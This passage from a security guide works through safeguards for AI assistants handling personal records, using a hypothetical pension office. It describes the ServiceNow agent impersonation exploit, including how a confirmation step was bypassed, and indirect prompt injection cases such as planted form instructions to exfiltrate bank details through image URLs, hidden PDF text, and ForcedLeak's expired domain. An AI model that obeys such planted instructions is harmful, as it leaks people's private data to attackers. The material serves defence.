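AppOmni judged this impersonation to be a fairly minor risk by itself, even though it let strangers pose as administrators. Virtual Agent could run only its fixed procedures, and it sent its replies to a preset address that the attacker did not control, so the attacker never saw them. The worst use that AppOmni describes was to have the chatbot forward a message to a human support worker, who might trust a request that seemed to come from an administrator.

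An AI agent made the one-way channel useful because the agent could carry out a whole task from a written request. Costello found an internal procedure that starts such agents. ServiceNow had built it for a separate interface that required a login, but the older chat interface could also start it without that login. The procedure ran any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to use, even one the customer had never made available in a chat.

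The product came with an example agent that had a tool for creating records in any table, including the tables of user accounts and their roles. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator told this agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role. The second step needed the new account's internal number, which the agent could see but the outsider could not, so the outsider asked for both steps in a single request. The outsider then used the ordinary forgotten-password procedure to get a password and logged in with full control of the system.

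As a safeguard, ServiceNow required the agent to ask for confirmation before it created a record. The agent sent the question to the preset address, where the attacker could not read it, but accepted the answer from the same conversation that had produced the request. Costello waited a few seconds and sent a message telling it to go ahead. This kind of confirmation can catch a model's misunderstanding or a user's mistake, but it can't catch an impostor, because the answer comes through the same unverified channel as the request.

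In the set notation, the attacker could choose u. The agent acted under the chosen user's identity, as it should with a user-bound credential, but when u is an administrator, B(u) is close to the whole system. The Instagram recovery tool had a similar flaw, because it accepted control of a mailbox as proof of owning an account. The pension office would repeat the mistake if it opened its helpdesk on a messaging app and matched people to their files by email address alone. A stranger who gave a clerk's address could then see what the clerk can see about 400,000 members.

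#### The fix and the evidence

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install the new versions. The catalogue entry, which MITRE (2026) published on 12 January, lists ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

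Nobody has reported a real attack. The US cyber security agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation on 14 January, and The Hacker News (2026) also found no evidence of one. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an intruder's requests would have run under real employees' names.

AppOmni called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That ranking needs some caution, because the company sells security for online business software and used the same article to advertise a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. But ServiceNow confirmed the core of the finding in its own description in the catalogue, which says that someone without a login could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do.

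### Tokens issued on the user's behalf

The pension office can give its assistant some of the driver's permissions without giving it the driver's login. The simplest user-bound design forwards the driver's session token to the backend. The assistant can then do everything the driver can do on the website, including changing the bank account, and the log shows only the driver.

Token exchange is more precise. The chat server sends the driver's token and its own credential to the office's identity server, the program that issues logins. The identity server returns a new token that identifies the driver as the person being served and the assistant as the one acting. The new token might work only for the payment-history function and expire after five minutes. The backend checks the token on every call.

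*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards body OASIS, recommends this method for agents that handle personal data. Permissions should narrow each time one program passes a task to another, and they must never exceed those of the person who delegated the task. The coalition also recommends that the final tool or database check the permissions again, because checking them only on entry leaves room for a confused deputy.

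A narrow token can reduce the chat's exposure below B(u) − E(u). If the driver's token works only for payment histories, the assistant can't reach the faulty summary function. But the flaw remains on the website, where the driver can still reach it with an ordinary login.

A twenty-year-old backend may not support such tokens. The office could place a gateway in front that reads the token and logs in to the old system with a service account. That is a reasonable compromise, but the gateway would have credentials that open all 400,000 files, so their safety would depend on its checks. The office would also have to block every route around the gateway.

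Permission decisions can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. An intruder takes over one of its components, and the agent keeps using stored permission decisions even though each request needs a new one. If the pension office withdraws a guardian's access to a member's file at noon, a token or stored decision from that morning should no longer open it.

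Even perfect permissions can't prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent a leak through a channel that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. Suppose the office allows the assistant to read the driver's payments and to email statements to the driver's accountant. If the driver asked for one month of payments to be sent, a manipulated assistant could send ten years of them using only permissions it legitimately held. To prevent this, the office would have to check what the email contains as well as whether the assistant may send it.

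### Fresh proof before sensitive actions

Before the assistant changes the driver's bank account, the office can require new proof that the driver is present, such as a code from an authenticator app. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this kind of extra check, or human approval, for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. The driver should enter the code on the office's login page, and the backend should block the change until the login system confirms the code. Asking the driver only to type "yes" in the chat would repeat ServiceNow's confirmation step.

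According to AppOmni, requiring a second factor when accounts are linked would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. It also warns that changing the setting is not enough. The script that links the accounts must contain the code that issues the challenge and checks the response. Without that code, a provider could appear protected on its settings page and still link accounts without a second factor.

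Frequent checks wear people down. NIST compares this with an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one to make the prompts stop. Users of an assistant that constantly asks for permission learn to click "allow" without reading. The pension office would do better to reserve the extra proof for a few actions, such as changing a bank account, postal address or email address. Someone could then read a payment history without that proof, and members who have lost their phones would need another way to prove who they are, which brings back the problem of account recovery.

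### Few tools, with checks on their arguments

ServiceNow's example agent was dangerous because its one tool could create any record in any table. The pension office could give its model a tool that can only submit a change of address for the signed-in member. An impostor could still misuse that tool but couldn't create an administrator account with it.

Narrow tools also limit the damage from a service account. If the model can only call a function that returns payment histories, the assistant can't fetch medical reports, even if the account can read them. But without an ownership check, it can still fetch the payment histories of 399,999 other people.

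*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three software toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer decide which tools the model may use, but by default none required a check on whether the values in a tool call were allowed. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain accepted a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The account number had the right format, and the standard set-up did not check whose it was.

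Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools. It blocks any tool that is not on its list, any restricted value outside an approved set, any payment above a ceiling and anything it can't evaluate. It can also require a one-time key for actions with consequences, so that a repeated call does not trigger a second payment. The approved values have to come from a source that the model cannot influence. For the pension office, that might be the list of bank accounts that each member has confirmed by letter.

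In its own author's tests on a limited set of attacks, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and then all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that learned from its refusals. Such a check can still easily go wrong. An early version let through a payment whose amount was the value "not a number", because comparing it with the ceiling did not show it to be too high.

The choice of model affects how often such a check has to block an action. In a related test of 27 models, the attacker hid a forbidden action in text that the model read and presented the action as necessary for the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 leading models in 19%. These figures count attempts, not successful thefts, and individual models varied widely. A busy helpdesk has a financial reason to choose a cheap model, so relying on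 the model's judgement for authorisation is unwise.

### Removing unused agents and accounts

The attack required ServiceNow's example agent to be active, but nobody had to be using it. AppOmni advises customers to review new agents before launch and to switch off agents that no longer serve a purpose. ServiceNow's management console marks agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

A customer that relied only on the 90-day mark could leave a newly installed example agent active for three months. An agent in daily use can also be too powerful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a stricter approach, in which the organisation keeps a register of approved agents, regularly compares it with the agents that are running, and denies access to any agent or key not on it.

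The pension office should include ordinary service accounts in that register. Its archive account belongs to an old program that no one thinks of as AI, but if a developer copies the account's password into the chat server, the helpdesk gains that account's access. Before removing an account that appears unused, the office has to find out what still depends on it, and in a system this old those dependencies may be undocumented.

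### Official advice is still unsettled

The six agencies say that organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad access to sensitive data. Read literally, this would allow the pension office an assistant that explains leaflets but not one that opens members' files. The Coalition for Secure AI is more permissive and accepts read-only access to sensitive data if the agent receives credentials for one task at a time and the data it can reach is strictly limited. For more capable agents that process personal data, it calls for the full set of controls, including token exchange and human involvement.

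Part of the disagreement may come from the word "agentic". The agencies mean systems that plan and act without continuous human intervention, and an assistant that looks up one payment for a signed-in member is a mild case. Their caution applies much more to an assistant that can change bank details or reset passwords.

Detailed standards are still being developed. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for online login, wrote that existing agent protocols showed a need for clearer advice on authentication and authorisation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, then asked the public basic questions on NIST's behalf, such as how to delegate a user's authority to an agent and how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when no one can fully predict what it will have to do.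 Their planned project concentrates on agents inside organisations and leaves public-facing ones, such as a pension helpdesk, for a possible later stage.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of them and is still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI). The project's planned practical guide has not yet appeared.

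## Searching old files whose permissions were never tidied

The pension office also gives the assistant to its clerks so they can look up rules while a member waits on the phone. A clerk asks how the office divides a pension after a divorce. The assistant explains the rule correctly and then names, as examples, three members whose pensions a court is dividing this year. The names come from an old spreadsheet on the shared drive, one of the 1,200 documents open to all staff by mistake. The clerk didn't know the spreadsheet existed.

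The assistant found the spreadsheet through the retrieval index. The file server checks permissions when someone opens an original file, but searching the index's copy bypasses the file server, so any permission check has to be rebuilt for the index.

### Building the index

A program first collects the documents by reading whatever its own account can open. If a developer points it at the whole drive, it reads all 60,000 documents, including drafts and forgotten files such as the divorce spreadsheet saved years ago. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, points out that people put personal data into documents without realising that a program will later index them.

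On the drive, each document has an access list of the people or groups who may open it. The program has to copy this list along with the text. When it cuts the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, it has to attach the list to each one. Otherwise, searches will treat a passage from a medical report the same as one from a leaflet. Even an accurate copy may be too broad for some passages, because the list covers the whole document. If a 40-page circular for all staff has an annex about one member's appeal, all staff will be able to retrieve passages from the annex.

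Next, the program converts each passage into a vector, the row of numbers that the search compares. This conversion does not encrypt the passage. A trained model can sometimes turn the vector back into a rough version of the text, so the vector needs the same protection as the document.

Once the program has stored all this, the office has two sets of permissions, which can stop matching. Suppose a clerk leaves the divorce team on Monday and a supervisor takes the clerk's name off 50 files. The file server blocks the clerk at once, but the index keeps returning passages from those files until the program copies the lists again, which might happen that night, or never if nobody scheduled it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a change of permissions affects every passage. If each of the 50 files has 40 passages, the index needs 2,000 updates. The office could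 avoid these updates when a clerk changes teams by storing the team's name in the index instead of the clerks' names and looking up each clerk's current teams at every search.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared splitting data across a specialised vector database, an ordinary database and a cache with keeping it all in a single ordinary database. The split version needed about 1,800 lines of code to keep its parts consistent, compared with about 120 for the single database. It also had seven identified ways its parts could become inconsistent, while the single database had none because a document's text and permissions change together or not at all.

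### Deleted documents that stay behind

After someone deletes the divorce spreadsheet from the drive, its passages stay in the index until the program removes them too. Comparing the index with the drive every night would catch most of these leftovers.

Records removed from the search results may still be on the disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into each of three vector databases and deleted a tenth of them, or marked them as deleted where the software had no delete function. They could still read the deleted records' vectors from the stored files in two of the databases. They couldn't read the third database's file format, but its files grew after the deletion, which suggests that it kept the vectors too.

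The team then used an existing model to turn deleted vectors back into text. From 98 records about living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. The model could have guessed some of these from similar records that were still live, so the researchers also tried 50 deleted records whose details appeared nowhere else, and recovered something from nine. Results varied with the type of text, from about half the surnames in invented patient records to almost nothing in intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand.

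An attacker needs the raw files to do this, for instance from a stray backup, and cannot do it through a chat window. The pension office's more pressing concern is whether it can truthfully tell a member that it has erased their data, as European law may require. The researchers' remedy is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key on deletion, which cut the recovery of personal details to zero and added about 0.005 milliseconds per record. It works only if the key is gone, and they found that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key recoverable too.

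### Relevance and permission

A search ranks passages by how close they are to the question. It takes no account of who is asking unless a developer adds that. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for returning a document d to a user u who asks question q as:

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the lowest relevance worth returning and P is the access rule. Ordinary search software supplies only the first half.

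Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, tested a permission check on an index shared by three invented departments with 100 documents each. They sent 300 questions aimed at another department's documents. Without the check, between 98% and 100% of the questions brought back at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. The check added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer. It also stopped all 90 attempts to get the assistant to ignore its rules. The 98% to 100% rates come from deliberate probing of a small artificial collection, so they don't measure how often an ordinary clerk's question would leak something.

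*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern for notes that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations. An unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 inputs to the model. Two designs that checked permissions before ranking put no forbidden items into 200,000 inputs. They also found more of the items the user was entitled to see, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up space in the limited number of search results.

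### Filtering before or after the search

The helpdesk can check permissions before or after the search results are ranked. Checking afterwards is easier to build, because a developer can add the check to almost any search software, but it makes answers worse in a large collection.

Suppose a clerk may see 3,000 of the office's 60,000 documents. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, call the ratio between the two the inflation factor:

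λ = 60,000 / 3,000 = 20

To return five permitted results, the search has to consider about 5 × 20 = 100 candidates. If it fetches only 25 and permitted documents are spread evenly among them, one or two remain after the filter. Arceo and Narsing measured this effect in a search that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. With 100 passages in the index, it found all of the best permitted ones. With 1,000 it found a tenth, and with 50,000 only 0.2%. Nothing leaked, but such an assistant would be close to useless, and a developer facing complaints might well be tempted to loosen the filter.

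The evidence on whether late filtering also leaks is less consistent. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which late filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. But Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with it, and neither did the memory study. The studies may have differed on whether to count a forbidden passage as exposed if it left the database but did not reach the model.

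Even under the more lenient definition, late filtering leaves little margin for error because only one filter keeps the forbidden passage from the model. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, filtering inside the database caused no leaks, while a bug in a filter outside the database caused leaks in 2 of 1,000 queries. At that rate, a helpdesk that gets 5,000 questions a day would have ten leaks daily.

Checking permissions only after a search has run can also leak information, even if no forbidden text is returned. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attackers who measure how long a database takes to process and filter a query, or examine small differences in the response. It calls this kind of filtering "fundamentally flawed" for databases that accept complex queries. These attacks are probably harder through a chat window, because the model's own delays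 vary by seconds.

Wherever the check runs, a fixed rule should make the decision. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to judge what each role could see and reached 85% accuracy on invented roles. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter did slightly better. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) permits or refuses each document before it reaches the model. It never reads the user's request, so a cleverly worded question can't change its decision.

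### The documents that pass every filter

None of this would have kept the divorce spreadsheet out of the clerk's answer, because its access list includes all staff and even a perfect filter would let it through. Arceo and Narsing found zero leaks, but they assumed that every document had the right owner from the start. Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage elsewhere in the literature almost always depend on conditions such as perfectly clean permission data.

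Administrators call the office's problem oversharing. The best-documented example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. Microsoft lists oversharing among the most common risks of introducing Copilot. Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, but Microsoft warns that this can include "broadly shared files that the user is unaware of". People upload files without checking who can open the folder, or share with a large group because that is quicker than naming individuals. Microsoft's guidance doesn't include figures for how many files or organisations this affects.

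How a file was shared also affects whether Copilot can find it. Under an event page posted by Gilbert (2025), a Microsoft employee explained that Copilot can immediately return a file shared with everyone in the organisation, but a file shared by link doesn't appear for a user until they have opened the link. Two files that look equally public in a permissions report may therefore not be equally easy to find through the assistant.

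#### Why the risk grows when no permission has changed

These files had stayed private because looking through them was tedious. A clerk who opened one document a minute, eight hours a day, would need 125 working days to get through the drive, but the assistant searches all of it for every question.

John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, quotes Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, making this argument. Bargury says company systems relied on the assumption that enough friction would deter curious people, "but agents don't get frustrated or tired". He also says Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access. This is weak evidence of how common such cases are, because he gives no number and Zenity sells security software for AI agents.

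How much the assistant increases the risk depends on how well people could already search the files. If an organisation has had good full-text search for years, anyone who types "divorce" can already find overshared files that contain the word. The assistant still adds some risk, because it matches by meaning and can bring up a file for someone who only wanted to know the rule. The risk grows much more at the pension office, which had no such search.

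The risk is greater still if the members' chat uses the same index. A developer might leave out the access lists because all staff can already read most of these documents, which would let 400,000 members search them too. Outsiders may also get in. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw that let attackers steal emails through crafted links before Microsoft repaired it.

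#### "The fault was already there"

A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in Polish by CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ma problem z oversharingiem*, said that many of the data-management problems around AI did not begin with AI. That is true of the pension office, where a patient, dishonest clerk could have read the 1,200 documents long before the assistant arrived. The assistant arguably helps the office by exposing the mistakes.

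An AI helpdesk can help find files with overly broad permissions before launch, if a few trusted testers ask the questions and someone has time to correct the access lists afterwards. They could spend a week asking about divorces, illnesses and debts, then fix the permissions on any records they shouldn't have been able to see. They would miss documents that nobody thought to ask about, so the office would also need a report of every file open to all staff.

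The argument is much weaker after launch. The people who find a wrongly shared file are then ordinary clerks, who may not realise that sharing it was a mistake or may prefer not to mention it. Correcting the list doesn't help a member whose divorce the whole office has already heard about. If a stranger finds the file through the public chat, the office may never learn about the mistake.

### A label that Copilot ignored

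Organisations can add a second safeguard by labelling items, for instance as confidential, and setting a rule that stops the assistant from processing anything with that label. In early 2026 this kind of rule failed in Copilot. In a service notice quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

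Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued a notice on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that the notice went largely unnoticed for two weeks, possibly because it described the fault only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". According to TechInformed, the published notices don't include when the fault began or how many organisations and emails it affected.

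The fault was milder than the headlines suggested. John reports that the emails were in users' own folders, so Copilot was summarising messages for people who could already open them. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft considered the fault a "non-issue". But customers had set the rule to keep these emails away from the AI tool, whoever was asking, and they got no warning when it failed. Office365ITPros pointed out that sent messages were an obvious thing to test.

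The same article describes a test in which the rule worked. Its author labelled an email about an invented project as confidential, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. This reply is harmless when the person asking wrote the email. At the pension office, a clerk would already learn too much from being told that a particular member has a confidential medical report on file.

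### Passages that mix in one answer

The model combines the passages that get through the filter into new text, which has no access list. If a medical adviser asks for a summary of one member's case and saves it in a general folder, anyone on the staff can then read facts from a restricted report, and the indexing program will collect the summary the next time it runs.

One answer is to give the summary the strictest label of any of its sources. According to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026), Microsoft does this for Copilot's spoken summaries when a user saves them to OneDrive, but a summary that stays in the Copilot notebook has no label yet. The rule is sensible, but a single confidential passage can restrict access to ten pages of harmless ones.

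Passages that are harmless separately can also reveal a sensitive fact when combined. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, warns that models can bypass document-level permissions by combining information across documents. Suppose a newsletter congratulates a driver on retiring in May, and a statistics sheet records that every driver who retired that month did so on health grounds. A clerk may be allowed to read both, but a model that combines them in an answer discloses that the driver retired on health grounds.

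The person who reads the answer may not be the person who asked, either. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the system must apply the access lists of everyone involved in an interaction. When a clerk has the assistant draft a letter to the bus driver, the search checks only the clerk's permissions, so the letter may include information the driver isn't allowed to see.

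Filtering the finished text does little to fix this. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed wording copied from protected documents. The filter reduced the copying of longer stretches to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The model had paraphrased the facts, which it could not have done if it had never received the passages containing them.

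### Filters, separate indexes or leaving files out

| Remedy | Main strength | Main cost | Does it stop wrongly shared files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission filter at query time | Fine control in one shared index | Access lists must stay current | No |
| Separate index for each group | A search can't cross into another group's index | Duplicate storage and more upkeep | Only if someone checks what goes in |
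| Leaving sensitive collections out | The assistant can't retrieve what isn't there | Some questions get no answer | Yes, for the collections left out |

Han and colleagues found that a shared index with late filtering is more efficient for users who may see most of a collection, whereas separate indexes are faster for users who may see only a small part. But with separate indexes, a document that five groups may read has to go into five of them. In their small example with three roles, a dedicated index for each role took up 1.5 times the original storage, and the number of possible role combinations grows quickly as roles are added. Their own design copies only some of the shared documents, within a storage limit that the operator sets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a design that filters both during and after the search and keeps a separate index for the most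 restricted files.

Most published results for such defences are favourable, but they deserve some caution. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 108 reported that the proposed defence improved protection, but the researchers had almost always tested their own designs. Only 16 papers considered an attacker who was an authorised user, as a nosy clerk would be.

Keeping files out of the assistant's reach requires the least trust in software. NHS England tells health workers that Copilot agents should not access patient record or triage systems, even where a connection is possible. But an assistant with fewer documents gives poorer answers, as Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns when describing a setting that hides chosen sites from Copilot. The setting doesn't change anyone's permissions, and users can still find files on those sites that they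 own or recently used. On a site with more than 500,000 items, it may need over a week to take full effect, so it is unsuitable for emergencies.

Microsoft presents this setting as a way to gain time. Its guide for administrators lists five steps: find the overshared sites, hide them, confirm that Copilot no longer shows their content, correct the permissions, and only then lift the restriction. The weak point is correcting the permissions, which is slow, dull and easy to postpone once the sites are hidden.

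The pension office can reduce the work by treating members and clerks differently. The members' chat needs only leaflets and circulars, so the office can build a separate index for it from a list of documents approved for publication. The chat would still find the circular that answers the bus driver's question about the smaller March payment. For the clerks, the office can filter by permission inside the database and leave out medical reports and court files until someone has checked their access lists. Clerks who need one of these files would have to open it from its folder, which takes a few more minutes each time but is worth doing for those files.

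## When stored records carry instructions to the assistant

The pension office's public enquiry form lets anyone add text to a member's file. A malicious message there can do little worse than waste a clerk's time, but an assistant that reads it may follow instructions in it. This is indirect prompt injection, and it can succeed even when every ownership check works.

### From the enquiry form to the clerk's screen

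A stranger enters the bus driver's member number in the form and begins the message with a normal question about an annual statement. The next paragraph is written for the assistant and disguised as a notice from the office's IT department. In it, the stranger asks the assistant to look up several other members' bank details and write them into the web address of a picture at the end of its answer.

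The old software stores all this. Three weeks later, the driver phones, and a clerk asks the assistant to summarize the driver's file. The chat server fetches the file and adds it to the model's input, after the office's standing instructions and the clerk's request. The clerk is allowed to open this file, so the permission check correctly lets the request through.

The model now has one long text in which the clerk asks for a summary and the stranger asks for bank details. If it follows both requests, it produces tool calls for the other members' files, and the chat server runs them because clerks are allowed to open those files too. The finished answer contains a good summary and the address of a picture. When the clerk's browser tries to load the picture, it sends the bank details to the stranger's server. The clerk sees only the summary and perhaps a broken picture icon.

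The stranger had no permissions and used the clerk's. A user-bound credential limits the theft to what the clerk may see, which at this office is nearly everything. The credential should help more in the members' chat, where the assistant has only the driver's permissions. But if the driver asks about the file there and the model reads the same message, the faulty summary function will still return the other 399,999 summaries. The stranger could then exploit the website's oldest flaw through the driver's session, without being able to log in.

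This isn't certain to work. The stranger has to guess which tools the assistant has, gets no reply, and must wait for someone to ask about the file. But the form is free to submit, and the stranger can leave differently worded messages in a few hundred other files.

### What is different about old records

An old form can reject an impossible date, but it has no set format to check free text against. Free-text fields can also be very large. The data security company Varonis (2025) reports that the description field in one Salesforce form that researchers abused in 2025 accepted up to 42,000 characters. That is enough space for roughly 7,000 words of instructions.

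Instructions to the assistant can also enter the records by routes other than the enquiry form. Clerks file members' emails and scans of their letters. Doctors send medical reports, employers send contribution lists, and payers can write anything in the reference line of a bank transfer. Storing all of this was sensible when only people read it.

Some of the text may be invisible to those people. Willison describes an example in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of such attacks. Abi Raghuram demonstrated it in September 2025 against the AI agent in Notion, a program for shared notes. A PDF contained white text on a white background, and when a user asked for a summary, the hidden text led the agent to read a private client list and send it out inside a web search. A forged medical report could do the same at the pension office, and a clerk who opened it first would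 see nothing odd.

Twenty years of unchecked content is probably less dangerous than it sounds, because hardly anyone can have planted instructions for a language model in 2006. More recent text deserves more suspicion, since an attacker can leave a message now for an assistant that the office won't launch until next year. Old notes can also contain commands by accident. For example, a clerk may have written in 2009 that colleagues should ignore the last letter and send everything to the daughter's address. A model could treat this as a current instruction, where a person would see the date and know it was old. Nobody knows how often that would happen.

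The office could search the files for suspicious messages before launch. After the Salesforce attack, customers were likewise advised to audit their existing records for unusual instructions (The Hacker News, 2025). Such a search takes little effort and will find crude attempts, but it can't show that the files are clean, because an attacker can word the same instruction in more ways than a search can anticipate.

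### Why prompts have no parameterised query

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, so a web developer has no way to pass the form message to the model purely as data.

A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a defence can keep them apart. A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The office's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the stranger's message all go into the same sequence. Developers can put markers around the message or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. Both make an attack harder, but the markers are only more tokens, and the trained model may still obey the stranger, though it is less likely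 to.

Willison, who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named it after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C, who disagrees with Willison about little else, considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect the same fix to work.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy had a fix for the confused compiler at Tymshare, but David C thinks nobody can fully remove this confusion from a language model. Designers should therefore assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use all of its tools, and should limit those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be wrong for the job.

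This argument is about whether a model can be guaranteed to resist injections, and it gives no reason to think that they succeed often. A model with no firm boundary between data and instructions could still resist 9,999 out of 10,000 injections. Whether that is good enough depends on what the one that succeeds can do.

David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger using the public form isn't allowed to read anyone's file, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open one while it processes the stranger's message. This complicates the clerk's summary because the message is in the middle of the file, and the office would have to process it separately.

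### Three conditions for stealing data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a quick test for whether an injection could steal data. The assistant must be able to read private data, read text that an attacker could have written, and have some way to send data out. The clerks' assistant meets all three conditions. If the office removes any one of them completely, the stranger's message can't be used to steal data, even if the model follows every instruction in it.

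| Condition removed | What the pension office changes | What the clerks lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant reads only leaflets and circulars | Any help with members' files |
| Text from outsiders | Form messages, emails and uploads stay out of the model's input | Summaries of correspondence |
| A way out | Answers load no outside pictures or links, and the assistant can't send email, open web pages or write where outsiders can read | Sending replies straight from the chat |

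The assistant's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up. According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all the reported attacks promptly, mostly by blocking the route data took out. But it is hard to be sure that every route is blocked. Data can leave through a tool that makes web requests, an image that loads automatically, a link the user clicks, or even a note in a file. If the assistant can write notes that members see on the website, a thief who is also a member could get it to write other people's bank details into the thief's own notes, then log in and read them.

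OpenAI took the same approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. The setting uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In a description quoted by Willison, OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and make its answers wrong.

The remaining attacks don't need to send data anywhere. A stored message might contain an instruction to replace the driver's bank account number with the attacker's, so that next month's pension would go to the attacker. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates a prompt injection that led an AI agent to book a trip for $0. A message could also cause the assistant's summary to state falsely that the caller has already proved their identity. The clerk may then do what the caller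 asks, so this attack can work even if the assistant has no tools. Requiring fresh proof of identity outside the chat protects the bank account, but the office mostly has to rely on clerks checking the file to catch a false summary.

### ForcedLeak and the five-dollar domain

Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep customer records, has a feature much like the pension office's enquiry form. This feature, Web-to-Lead, lets a company put a public form on its website and stores each reply as a lead, meaning a possible customer. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, can read these leads.

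Noma Security found that the form could carry instructions to the agent. It named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025. In the attack The Hacker News describes, an outsider submits the form with instructions in the description field. Later, an employee asks Agentforce about the new lead in the usual way. The agent carries out both the employee's request and the outsider's instructions, collecting data on other leads and putting it into an image's web address.

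Salesforce limited the sites from which a browser could load images on its pages, using a list called a content security policy. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma's researchers registered it and received the lead data in their own server's log.

Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from producing links to addresses outside a trusted list. The company fairly described this as a defence for use "after a successful prompt injection", since it blocks a route for data to leave but leaves the model as likely as before to follow injected instructions. Varonis called the flaw "not theoretical", and it worked in the demonstration, though The Hacker News mentioned no victims.

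Seven months later, a public lead form led Agentforce to disclose records again. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that this time the agent sent them by email. A list of trusted web addresses does little to stop leaks by email, and an organisation that blocks one channel at a time should probably expect similar leaks through others. The same article describes a related flaw in Microsoft Copilot, where text in a SharePoint form could trigger connected actions and send customer data to an attacker's mailbox. Capsule Security found both flaws, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), and both companies repaired them.

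### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase provides databases for software developers and publishes a connector that lets an AI assistant query them. The connector is built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. In mid-2025 the firm General Analysis showed how a customer could use a support ticket to read secrets through this connector. Willison (2025) explains the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

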